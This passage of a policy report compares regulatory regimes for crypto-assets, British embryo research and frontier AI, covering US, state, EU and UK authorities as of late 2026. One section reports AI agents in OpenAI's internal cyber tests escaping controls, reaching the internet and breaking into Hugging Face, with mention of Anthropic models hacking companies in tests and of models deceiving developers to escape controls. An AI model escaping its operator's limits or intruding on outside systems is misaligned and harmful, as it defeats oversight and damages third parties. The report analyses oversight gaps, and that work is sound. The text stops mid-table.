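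The SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026) sorts tokens into five categories and treats only one, digital securities, as always being securities. It lists 16 tokens as digital commodities, whose value comes from a working network and supply and demand. These include XRP, Solana and Cardano, which all featured in earlier SEC lawsuits. The document also clarifies the overlap by explaining that a token that is not a security can still be sold under an investment contract, and can later separate from that contract when the issuer keeps its promises or fails to. In the storage example, the SEC would oversee the original sale but not the tokens that people use three years later.

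Under the interpretation, the Howey test still binds the agencies. Congress had not amended the securities laws' basic definition either, so the change was in the SEC's leadership and the president who appointed it. This is close to a pure case of coalitional drift. The new position contradicts the old one less than it seems to, because several of the old lawsuits concerned how companies had sold tokens, and the interpretation still allows such claims. But for an exchange deciding whether to list Solana, the practical answer was the opposite of what it had been in 2023.

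In August 2026 the SEC proposed formal rules, *Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026), that would let issuers raise up to $5 million over four years, or up to $75 million in any year, without full registration. According to Latham & Watkins' *SEC Proposes Tailored Exemptions for Cryptoasset Offerings* (2026), an issuer that had finished the promised work or permanently stopped it could certify that its investment contract had ended, though the SEC could challenge the certificate. States would lose most of their power to require registration but could still prosecute fraud.

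Congress has found it harder to pass a statute. In July 2025 the House voted 294 to 134 for the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, which would divide oversight between the two agencies. A Senate motion to take up the bill failed on 15 September 2026, with 49 votes in favour and 50 against, when it needed 60 to pass. Crypto Valley Journal's *Clarity Act* (2026) describes two main disputes, over ethics rules for officials who own crypto-assets and whether dollar-backed tokens may pay interest. The Trump family's crypto businesses made the ethics question especially difficult. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and MeriTalk's *House Democrats See Path to Reviving CLARITY Act in 2027* (2026) quotes two of them who hope to pass a new version.

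The agencies have continued to act without it. In September the SEC created five-year exemptions for trading shares in token form. In October the CFTC sought comments on a plan for crypto trading with borrowed money. *CFTC Plan Could Sweep In Fully Paid Crypto Purchases* (Hartman, Schwartz and Healy, 2026) notes that the plan may extend to purchases that customers pay for in full. That would fill part of the spot-trading gap, but it would rest on the agency's reading of its existing powers. *SEC Broker Crypto Rule Proposal Clears White House Review* (Keely, 2026) reported on 3 December that another SEC proposal, for brokers who handle crypto-assets, was close to publication.

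Two Republicans who support the bill disagree about how long such rules can last. The Block's *Hill, Moreno blame delays for missed Clarity Act window* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Moreno thinks careful rulemaking could achieve 80% of the bill's aims in a form that "can't be unwound". Representative French Hill argued in a separate interview that agency rules are open to litigation and not permanent. Moreno is right that a formal rule is harder to reverse than an interpretation, since an agency must consult again and justify the change in court. But past reversals support Hill's view. The SEC reversed its general approach within 14 months, and a court struck down an APHIS rule that had taken 12 years to finish after it was first proposed. Some Senate Democrats have already asked the SEC to withdraw its August proposal, according to CryptoPotato's *Washington's Crypto Policy Showdown*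 (2026).

### A regulator for embryos

Louise Brown, the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in 1978. Four years later the British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider what the law should allow. In its 1984 report, the committee recommended a licensing authority for fertility treatment and embryo research, and a ban on growing any embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. At about that point a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, after which an embryo normally can no longer split into twins. The limit was also easy to enforce because it was a fixed number of days.

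The report did not produce agreement. Three of the committee's 16 members opposed all research on embryos, and in February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill to ban it, but the bill ran out of time. Doctors and scientists set up a voluntary licensing body that year and spent the next five years explaining their work to MPs, who voted 364 to 193 in 1990 to allow research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) opened the following year.

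Parliament kept the main ethical decisions for itself. The Act makes it a crime to keep an embryo beyond the 14-day limit or to place a non-human embryo in a woman, and the HFEA cannot license either. Ministers can adjust some other limits through regulations, which both Houses must approve. Within those boundaries, the HFEA licenses clinics and research projects, inspects them and writes a code of practice. Its chair cannot be a doctor or an embryo researcher.

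The Act described an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", but the cloning technique that produced Dolly the sheep in 1996 involves no fertilisation. In November 2001 a judge ruled that cloned human embryos fell outside the Act, and Parliament quickly banned placing them in a woman. In 2003 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that the Act did cover them, because Parliament had clearly meant to protect live human embryos however they were made. An American court had refused to read the Audio Home Recording Act broadly enough to cover computer drives.

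The HFEA also used its discretion in 2001, when it decided that parents could test embryos to find one whose tissue matched that of a sick sibling. Opponents argued that it had exceeded its powers, but the House of Lords upheld the decision in 2005, and Parliament wrote conditions for such tests into law in 2008.

### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in that DNA can cause fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the main genetic material from the mother's egg, or from an embryo, into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria. The child has DNA from three people, and a daughter can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children.

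The government began reviewing the 1990 Act in 2004. Pincock, in *UK consults on embryo law*, reported that the public consultation covered research into mitochondrial disease. In 2008 Parliament banned treatment using eggs or embryos with altered DNA, but it let ministers make an exception by regulation for serious mitochondrial disease. A later Parliament could therefore decide whether to allow the exception without revising the whole Act.

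The HFEA then organised scientific reviews and a public consultation. In February 2015 the Commons approved regulations by 382 votes to 128, and the Lords by 280 to 48. After a final scientific review, the HFEA licensed a clinic in Newcastle in March 2017, but it still had to approve each patient individually. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported the births of eight babies. Nine years from the 2008 power to the first licence is slow for families at risk. In the United States, however, Congress has barred the FDA since December 2015 from considering applications for treatments that would make heritable changes to embryos.

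### What the 1990 Act misses

Scientists can now grow structures from stem cells that closely resemble early embryos. These models do not count as embryos under the Act, although some have a heartbeat and traces of blood (Fleischer, *'No nameless horrors'*, 2024). Researchers therefore need no HFEA licence and face no 14-day limit. Scientists and ethicists published a voluntary code in 2024. In July 2025 a health minister told Parliament that the government had made no formal assessment of how to regulate the models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Human Embryo Experiments* (2025). No current model appears able to develop into a baby, so the gap has probably done little harm yet. If a future model could, a court might use the 2003 cloning judgment to bring it within the Act, but scientists would not know until a lawsuit settled the question.

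Online fertility services fall into another gap, which affects more people today. The HFEA licenses physical premises, but companies now sell advice, tests and coordination online and send patients to licensed clinics only for procedures such as egg collection. HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026) warns that some of these companies give the impression that the HFEA regulates them, and even list an "HFEA regulatory fee" among their prices. One well-known online provider, Apricity, closed suddenly in December 2024. The HFEA also cannot fine clinics. It can suspend or remove a clinic's licence, but this may interrupt patients' treatment.

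Parliament last amended the Act in 2008. The HFEA proposed changes in *Modernising fertility law* (2023), including an explicit duty to protect patients, which the Act lacks. In January 2026 ministers were still discussing its priorities. Their reluctance may be partly political. In a debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer who favours reform acknowledged the risk that legislators would "pile in with restrictions" once the Act was open for amendment.

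### Speed, clarity, gaps and drift

| | Speed | Clarity | Main gaps | Resistance to drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US biotechnology | Framework 18 months after the first proposal, but 20 years to approve the salmon | Depends on a product's legal category | Some plants made without pest DNA | Moderate: statutes stable, but plant rules changed in 2020 and 2024 |
| US crypto-assets | No general statute by December 2026 | Poor until 2026, and still easy to revoke | Spot trading platforms | Weak: the SEC reversed course after an election |
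| British embryo research | 12 years from the first IVF birth to the Act | Good inside licensed clinics | Embryo models and online services | Strong: 14-day limit unchanged since 1990 |

By stretching old laws, the United States gave biotechnology companies a regulator to apply to almost at once, but it postponed the hard questions until a particular product raised them. Britain held much of its debate about IVF before it created a regulator. The 12-year wait was less dangerous than it might have been, because doctors and scientists ran a voluntary system in the meantime and few clinics offered IVF. A wait that long would matter more for a product that spread to millions of people within two years.

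The HFEA's mandate has stayed stable largely because Parliament did not delegate the power to change it. BioNews' *NCOB director calls for modernisation of embryo and fertility research regulations* reports that the HFEA now thinks scientists should be able to study embryos for up to 28 days, but the regulator has to ask Parliament for the change. The SEC, by contrast, could give up much of its claim over tokens by publishing an interpretation. The limits that keep the HFEA from drifting also prevent it from regulating an online clinic or fining a bad clinic. In that sense, it has policy drift instead of bureaucratic drift. A separate regulator is also vulnerable to politicians. Ministers proposed in 2010 to abolish the HFEA and share out its work, and dropped the idea only in 2013.

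### Why the comparison is unreliable

The HFEA's better record is due partly to British politics, not only to its design. A British government with a majority in the Commons can usually pass a bill it wants, and MPs voted on embryo research according to conscience. In the US Senate, most bills need 60 votes out of 100. If Warnock's proposals had faced that rule, in a country more divided over abortion, they might have ended up where the Clarity Act is now.

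The industries also differ in size. About 6,000 patients had IVF in Britain in 1991, many in clinics owned by the National Health Service or by the doctors who ran them. Crypto companies' political committees spent more than $130 million on the 2024 American elections. A rich industry can lobby Congress for favourable rules and challenge unfavourable ones in court, while early fertility doctors could do little of either. The HFEA has found its work harder as the fertility industry has grown. In 2023 more than 52,000 patients had IVF, and most clinics were privately owned.

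The risks also differ. People who lose money on a token can sometimes recover it, while an engineered fish that breeds in the wild may be impossible to recall. Many people object to embryo research on principle, which gave legislators a reason to set limits themselves. Biotechnology also covers crops, animals, microbes and medicines, so a single regulator for all of them would need to know far more than one that licenses clinics.

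Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems. In one week of July 2025, the House passed both the Clarity Act and the GENIUS Act, which regulates dollar-backed tokens called payment stablecoins. The Senate had already approved the GENIUS Act by 68 votes to 30. Both bills faced the same Congress, industry and president, so American politics did not make a statute impossible. The GENIUS Act was narrower and left the boundary between the SEC and the CFTC mostly alone. It still divided the work among regulators, and Legal 500's *Blockchain And Digital Assets News And Trends* (2026) lists five federal bodies that have proposed rules under it before it takes effect on 18 January 2027.

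## Who has authority over frontier AI now?

The European Union and three American states have written new laws for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The US federal government and the UK government rely mainly on older laws and on institutes that test models with the developers' consent. Governments used both approaches for earlier inventions. As of December 2026, only the European Commission among these authorities has an explicit legal power to take a frontier model off the market.

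### Testing by consent in Washington

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards. No statute created the institute, so the administration sets its tasks. It cannot demand access to a model, fine a company or delay a release.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made CAISI the industry's main contact in government for testing. It was to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, compare American systems with those of adversaries, and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.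 The last task gives CAISI a mild dual mandate, since it tests companies' products and also defends those companies abroad.

CAISI depends on voluntary agreements with developers. When NIST (2026) announced in May that it was expanding these agreements, it said that developers often supply models with reduced or no safeguards, which lets evaluators see the worst a model could do. Few regulators get this much access, but a developer can refuse it without penalty.

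A month later President Trump gave the leading role to other agencies. In his executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, he told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The agencies need only consult the Commerce Department, and the order rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licence.

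A model may therefore go to CAISI for an unclassified cyber evaluation and to the NSA for a classified one. That overlap could be useful if the two agencies test separately. The order's threshold concerns only cyber abilities, so a model that was unusually good at designing biological viruses but mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. The government would then depend on CAISI's own agreements to examine that model.

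The Next Web reported that the White House finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it, although the document is not classified. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that only a handful of companies attended the briefing. Much of the industry does not know which models the framework covers or who the trusted partners are. Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them. It is less clear why the participating agencies' duties, for example, should be secret.

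On 29 September, the heads or senior executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed an accord with Trump after reports of AI agents escaping their developers' control. It calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks, but El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* says it seems to have no legal force. The same day, Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, but did not say what authority it would have. The force has 120 days to recommend a federal role and will examine how companies report AI incidents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

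Some federal agencies have binding powers that affect AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, and the Justice Department prosecutes computer crime. But Congress has given no agency general authority over how companies train, test or release frontier models. Within Congress, some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a select panel on AI after the November elections to protect their jurisdictions, according to reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

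### Three state laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

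California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. The Office is better known for its work on earthquakes and wildfires, and the law gives it no power to inspect laboratories. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

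New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has a similar design. Large developers must report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits this ban.

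Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It goes further than the others by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

| Matter | Binding state law | Voluntary federal arrangement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | California, then New York and Illinois from 2027 | The September accord calls for risk assessments | Overlap |
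| Incident reports | California within 15 days, New York within 72 hours from 2027 | Companies may report to NIST's centre and the NSA | Overlap, with different deadlines |
| Outside audits | Illinois from 2028 | The September accord calls for outside reviews | One state with binding authority |
| Government tests before release | None | NIST's centre and the NSA | Gap in binding authority |
| Blocking a release | None | None | Gap |

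The overlaps should be manageable. If a developer discovers in February 2027 that it has had an incident covered by both California's law and New York's, it must report to New York within three days and to California within 15. It can write one report by the earlier deadline and send it to both states. Different definitions of an incident would cause more trouble than different deadlines. But no state can veto a release, so these laws do not add chances for a mistaken refusal, as each additional permit required for a power station does.

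The revenue threshold is a bigger weakness. A well-funded laboratory with a powerful model but few paying customers would not have to publish a safety framework in California, even if its model were as dangerous as a larger rival's.

Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025 he signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (The White House, 2025), in which he accused his predecessor of trying to "paralyze this industry". He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. An executive order cannot repeal state laws. Preempting them requires a new Act of Congress or a court ruling based on existing federal law. Illinois passed its law several months after the order.

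### The European Commission and the member states

The EU's AI Act of 2024 assigns AI models and the products built with them to different regulators. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. If a Spanish company builds a recruitment tool on an American developer's model, the AI Office is responsible for the model and Spain's AI agency is responsible for the tool. If the tool treats women unfairly, the two regulators may need each other's information to find out whether the fault lies in the model or in how the Spanish company used it.

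The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must evaluate them, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, gave the AI Office a larger role where one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. National authorities kept some fields, such as policing. The amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, in two stages, to December 2027 and August 2028, so national authorities have fewer rules to enforce in the meantime. According to a draft of the amendment, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Act aims to promote the uptake of AI as well as improve the internal market.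 The Act also aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so the AI Office too must balance several goals.

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a developer just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*, and its powers apply wherever the company has its headquarters. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

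Earlier in 2026, the Commission had to rely on AI companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. OpenAI granted it access to a new model, but the Commission did not yet have access to Anthropic's Mythos. A Commission spokesman said it would ensure that it received access "if needed" once its powers began (quoted in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

It is less clear whether those powers reach a model that a company is still testing. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. On a plain reading, this covers tests of an unreleased model on the developer's own computers. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that phrase as a planned trial of a system outside the laboratory. A developer whose agents left the laboratory could argue that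 it never planned for them to do so.

Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally, or once people in the EU use its output. On this view, a model that engineers use every day to write code could be "in service" long before any customer sees it. Tests before internal deployment could still be exempt, so the dispute is now about when testing ends and use begins, since a company could use an agent for months and call all of it research.

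Applying the Act to internal use seems sensible because an agent can harm outsiders before anyone sells it. But the exemption's wording is broad, and a court might well hold that only legislators can narrow it. The Commission may soon test whether the Act covers internal use. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month.

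### Britain's institute without powers

Britain's AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Like its American counterpart, it has no statute of its own and tests models by agreement. Its budget is about eight times the $10 million a year that the American centre receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

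Regulators such as the Information Commissioner's Office, Ofcom and the medicines regulator have binding authority and can act on a model's effects in their own fields. A model that nobody has yet put into a product may fall outside all of their remits, even if it is good at designing weapons.

The British government said in the King's Speech of July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for the most powerful AI models. It published no bill in the parliamentary session that followed, and as of late 2026 Britain has no frontier AI statute.

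### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests of its models' cyber abilities, AI agents got past the company's controls, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. It told law enforcement about the breach without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later.

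OpenAI (2026) then asked outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its account. It also worked with METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to assess the models' behaviour. In its August technical report, OpenAI concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. If so, outsiders were less protected from the company's research than from its public products.

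There had also been earlier warning signs. In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that the agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site on 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May event, but researchers thought the probing went beyond what OpenAI had described. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* adds that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had reported them. This weakens the case for letting developers decide what to report, although a duty to report would not have helped with events that OpenAI had failed to notice.

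Nobody in the US federal government had a clear right to be notified by OpenAI in July. Congress passed a cyber-incident reporting law in 2022, but CISA's rule to put it into effect was still under White House review in November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule will mainly bind critical infrastructure organisations that are attacked, so it might one day require a hacked hospital to report, but not the developer whose agent hacked it.

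In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA recognised the difference in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break their operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The agencies ask developers to report control incidents and near-misses to NIST's centre and the NSA, but reporting is voluntary (The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). The May probing would probably have counted as at least a near-miss.

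The FBI and the Justice Department could investigate the break-in as a computer crime. A prosecution would be difficult because the main offences require someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

It is debatable whether California's SB 53 required OpenAI to report the break-in to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law counts a loss of control as a reportable critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but not in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI could argue that this exception applies because the break-in began in a hacking evaluation. A critic could answer that the evaluation was meant to measure hacking, not to see whether the agents would escape. Even if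 the exception does not apply, the deception must demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

The attorney general could still investigate whether OpenAI had followed its published framework. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force.

In Europe, developers of models with systemic risk have had to report serious incidents to the AI Office since August 2025. Whether that duty covered OpenAI's tests depends partly on the research exemption and on which models were involved. OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission by 31 July, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic had just disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during tests. Until 2 August, the Commission could not have fined either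 company for failing to report. Hugging Face had a separate duty under data protection law to notify a European authority within 72 hours if the breach put people's personal data at risk.

OpenAI's managers could stop the tests at any time, but no American AI law gave an official that power. Hugging Face could have asked a federal court to forbid further intrusions, but for five days it did not know whom to sue. The AI Office can now require a developer to reduce a systemic risk, though the research exemption may prevent it from doing so for internal tests. Its power to withdraw a model from sale would not help much, because a developer can keep testing a model it does not sell.

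In the table, "settled" means the law clearly gave a body authority over the July incident. "Disputed" means lawyers could reasonably disagree, and "nobody" means no public body had authority under the laws discussed here.

| Bodies | Who had to be told? | Who could investigate? | Who could order a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI and cyber agencies (CAISI, NSA, CISA) | Nobody | Nobody with power to compel answers | Nobody |
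| US law enforcement | Nobody | Settled: FBI and Justice Department, for a crime | Nobody, without a court |
| California | Disputed: Office of Emergency Services | Settled: attorney general, for breaches of SB 53 | Nobody |
| New York and Illinois | Nobody until 2027 | Nobody until 2027 | Nobody |
| EU AI Office | Disputed | Disputed, with enforcement powers only from August | Disputed, and only from August |
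| EU data protection authorities | Settled, if personal data was at risk | Settled, for the data breach | Nobody, for the tests |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

Several bodies could have investigated the incident afterwards, but only the company that caused it could have ended it quickly. Merging the agencies in the table would not change that, because none of them clearly had the power to stop the tests. If the same thing happened in February 2027, New York's 72-hour deadline might bring an earlier report, but officials there would still lack that power.

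### Two institutes change their names

The American and British AI institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Neither is a full regulator, but the test for mandate drift still applies. The test is whether someone accountable decided on the change and whether outsiders can tell what the institute now puts first.

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced in February 2025 that the AI Security Institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Its work changed less than its new name suggests, since it had already been testing for dangerous capabilities and later funded research into keeping AI systems under human control. A minister answerable to Parliament made the decision and explained the priorities, so this looks like an open change of policy rather than mandate drift.

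Lutnick's decision to rename the institute four months later was just as public. Carvao (2025) interpreted the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the change as the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Both are partly right, because CAISI kept testing models for dangerous capabilities but also gained the job of resisting foreign regulation. Lutnick published the list of tasks, so outsiders could see both, but he did not say which should come first if testing embarrassed an American company.

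The centre's conduct in 2026 was much closer to drift. In April its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days, and his replacement resigned within months. In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, asked Lutnick why the centre had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. By November it had stopped publishing research altogether. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and prominence. But no official has publicly explained the change, and without published results outsiders cannot tell whether the centre still gives priority to testing.

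The centre's second renaming matters less. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence after Trump's September order. The order, whose text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, changed the government's terminology but gave the centre no new task.

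## What AI regulator is the US Congress considering, and could it be independent?

The main federal proposal for regulating frontier AI is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. Under the bill, a new official in the Commerce Department would write safety rules and license private organisations to check the largest developers. The Commerce Secretary could halt work on a dangerous model.

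This regulator would not be independent of the president. Congress could protect it more than the bill does, but since June 2026 Congress can no longer rely on its traditional method of forbidding the president to dismiss a regulator's leaders without good cause.

### The end of removal protection

Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the law let the president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners without alleging any of these, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court had upheld this limit on dismissing FTC commissioners.

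On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled against her six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so officials who carry out the law are using his power. Voters can hold him responsible for those officials only if he can dismiss them. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies, and the Court considered all of this executive work. It overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision. Roberts added that protecting agencies from the president had never freed them from politics, because it often made them more obedient to Congress.

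The ruling directly concerns only the FTC, but dozens of other commissions have similar clauses that now look precarious, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). An AI regulator that wrote rules for developers and enforced them would use the same kinds of power as the FTC, so a clause protecting its head from removal would almost certainly fail.

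The Court made one exception the same day, for the Federal Reserve, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). It held that Congress may limit the president's power to dismiss its governors, because the Federal Reserve follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses kept largely outside presidential control. Trump had tried to dismiss one governor, Lisa Cook, over an allegation of mortgage fraud. By five votes to four, the Court let her stay in office while her case continues, because he had not given her proper notice and a chance to respond. It did not decide whether the allegation was a good enough reason to dismiss her.

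The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes this as the only exception so far. It suggests that officials elsewhere might need a founding-era precedent to win the same protection, but an AI regulator would struggle to find one.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters in *Slaughter*, argued that the Constitution leaves removal to Congress and the president, who had been creating agencies like the FTC together for well over a century. She also asked why the founders' fear of political interference should protect only agencies that influence monetary policy. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who was in the *Slaughter* majority, seems to have shared some of this concern. She dissented in *Cook* and saw "serious tension" between the two decisions.

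Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority in *Slaughter* but worried about the result. Congress had given independent agencies wide power to make rules, perhaps because the president did not control them, and now he does. Taking that power back would require a new law, which a president would probably veto, so in practice it would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Congress therefore needs to be careful about how much power it gives an AI regulator.

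### The protections that remain

When the Court strikes down a removal clause, it usually leaves the rest of the statute in place. Gersen's view of independence as a bundle of protections therefore still applies, but most of the other protections are weaker once the president can dismiss the officials they cover.

| Protection | What it still does | Strength without removal protection |
|---|---|---|
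| Senate confirmation | Lets senators reject a nominee | Moderate at appointment, weak afterwards |
| Fixed terms | Set the latest date an official must leave or be reappointed | Weak |
| Seats for both parties | Limit whom the president may appoint | Weak |
| Minimum numbers for a decision | Stop a depleted commission from acting | Strong, but only as a brake |
| Separate funding | Protects the budget from Congress | Weak against the president |
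| Duties to consult and publish | Show outsiders what the regulator is doing | Moderate |
| Courts | Overturn unlawful or arbitrary decisions | Strong against actions, weak against inaction |

The FTC has fixed terms and a limit on how many members can come from one party, but Trump dismissed Slaughter during her second term, and by June 2026 the Commission had only two members, both Republicans. Sotomayor warned that a president could in theory dismiss everyone except the chair.

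A quorum rule, which sets the minimum number of members a commission needs to act, gives the Senate some leverage because senators can refuse to fill empty seats. Congress could also require a large majority for major decisions, so that at least one member from the other party had to agree. Both rules make an agency harder to misuse but also easier to disable. In January 2025, Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, which left the Board with too few members to decide cases. A quorum rule would be dangerous for an AI regulator that had to stop a model within hours.

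Separate funding helps only if the regulator's head wants the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau still draws its budget from the Federal Reserve, but in February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, declined to request the next payment.

Procedural duties and courts probably offer the most reliable protection, because they bind whoever the president appoints, including a new head who wants to reverse a formal rule. But courts are much less willing to order a regulator to investigate when it has chosen not to.

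The president also has ways to influence a regulator without dismissing anyone. In 2025 Trump extended the White House's review of major rules to many independent agencies. His administration has also made tens of thousands more federal employees easier to dismiss. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University quoted in the ABA Journal, found the language of *Slaughter* broad enough to raise questions about civil servants' protections too. For an AI regulator, protecting staff could matter as much as protecting its head, because its engineers would be the people who tell the leadership that a model is unsafe.

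### An official created in a definition

The House bill creates its regulator in a list of definitions. One entry there establishes the post of Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and lets the Commerce Secretary choose who fills it. The bill sets no term for the post and requires no expertise. The Senate would not vote on the appointment, although it does for the department's other under secretaries. The bill also authorises no budget for the office, and the only fees the office can collect must cover the cost of registering developers.

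An earlier draft would have given most of this work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, along with $100 million a year for three years and permission to pay technical experts more than normal government rates. The bill does not mention the Center.

Congress probably could not protect the Under Secretary from dismissal. Someone appointed by a department head counts as an "inferior officer", and *Slaughter* did not settle how far Congress may protect such officers. But the Court's earlier cases allowed protection only for inferior officers with limited duties and no role in making policy, and the Under Secretary would write national rules for an entire industry.

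The bill divides developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Test | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, and report the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
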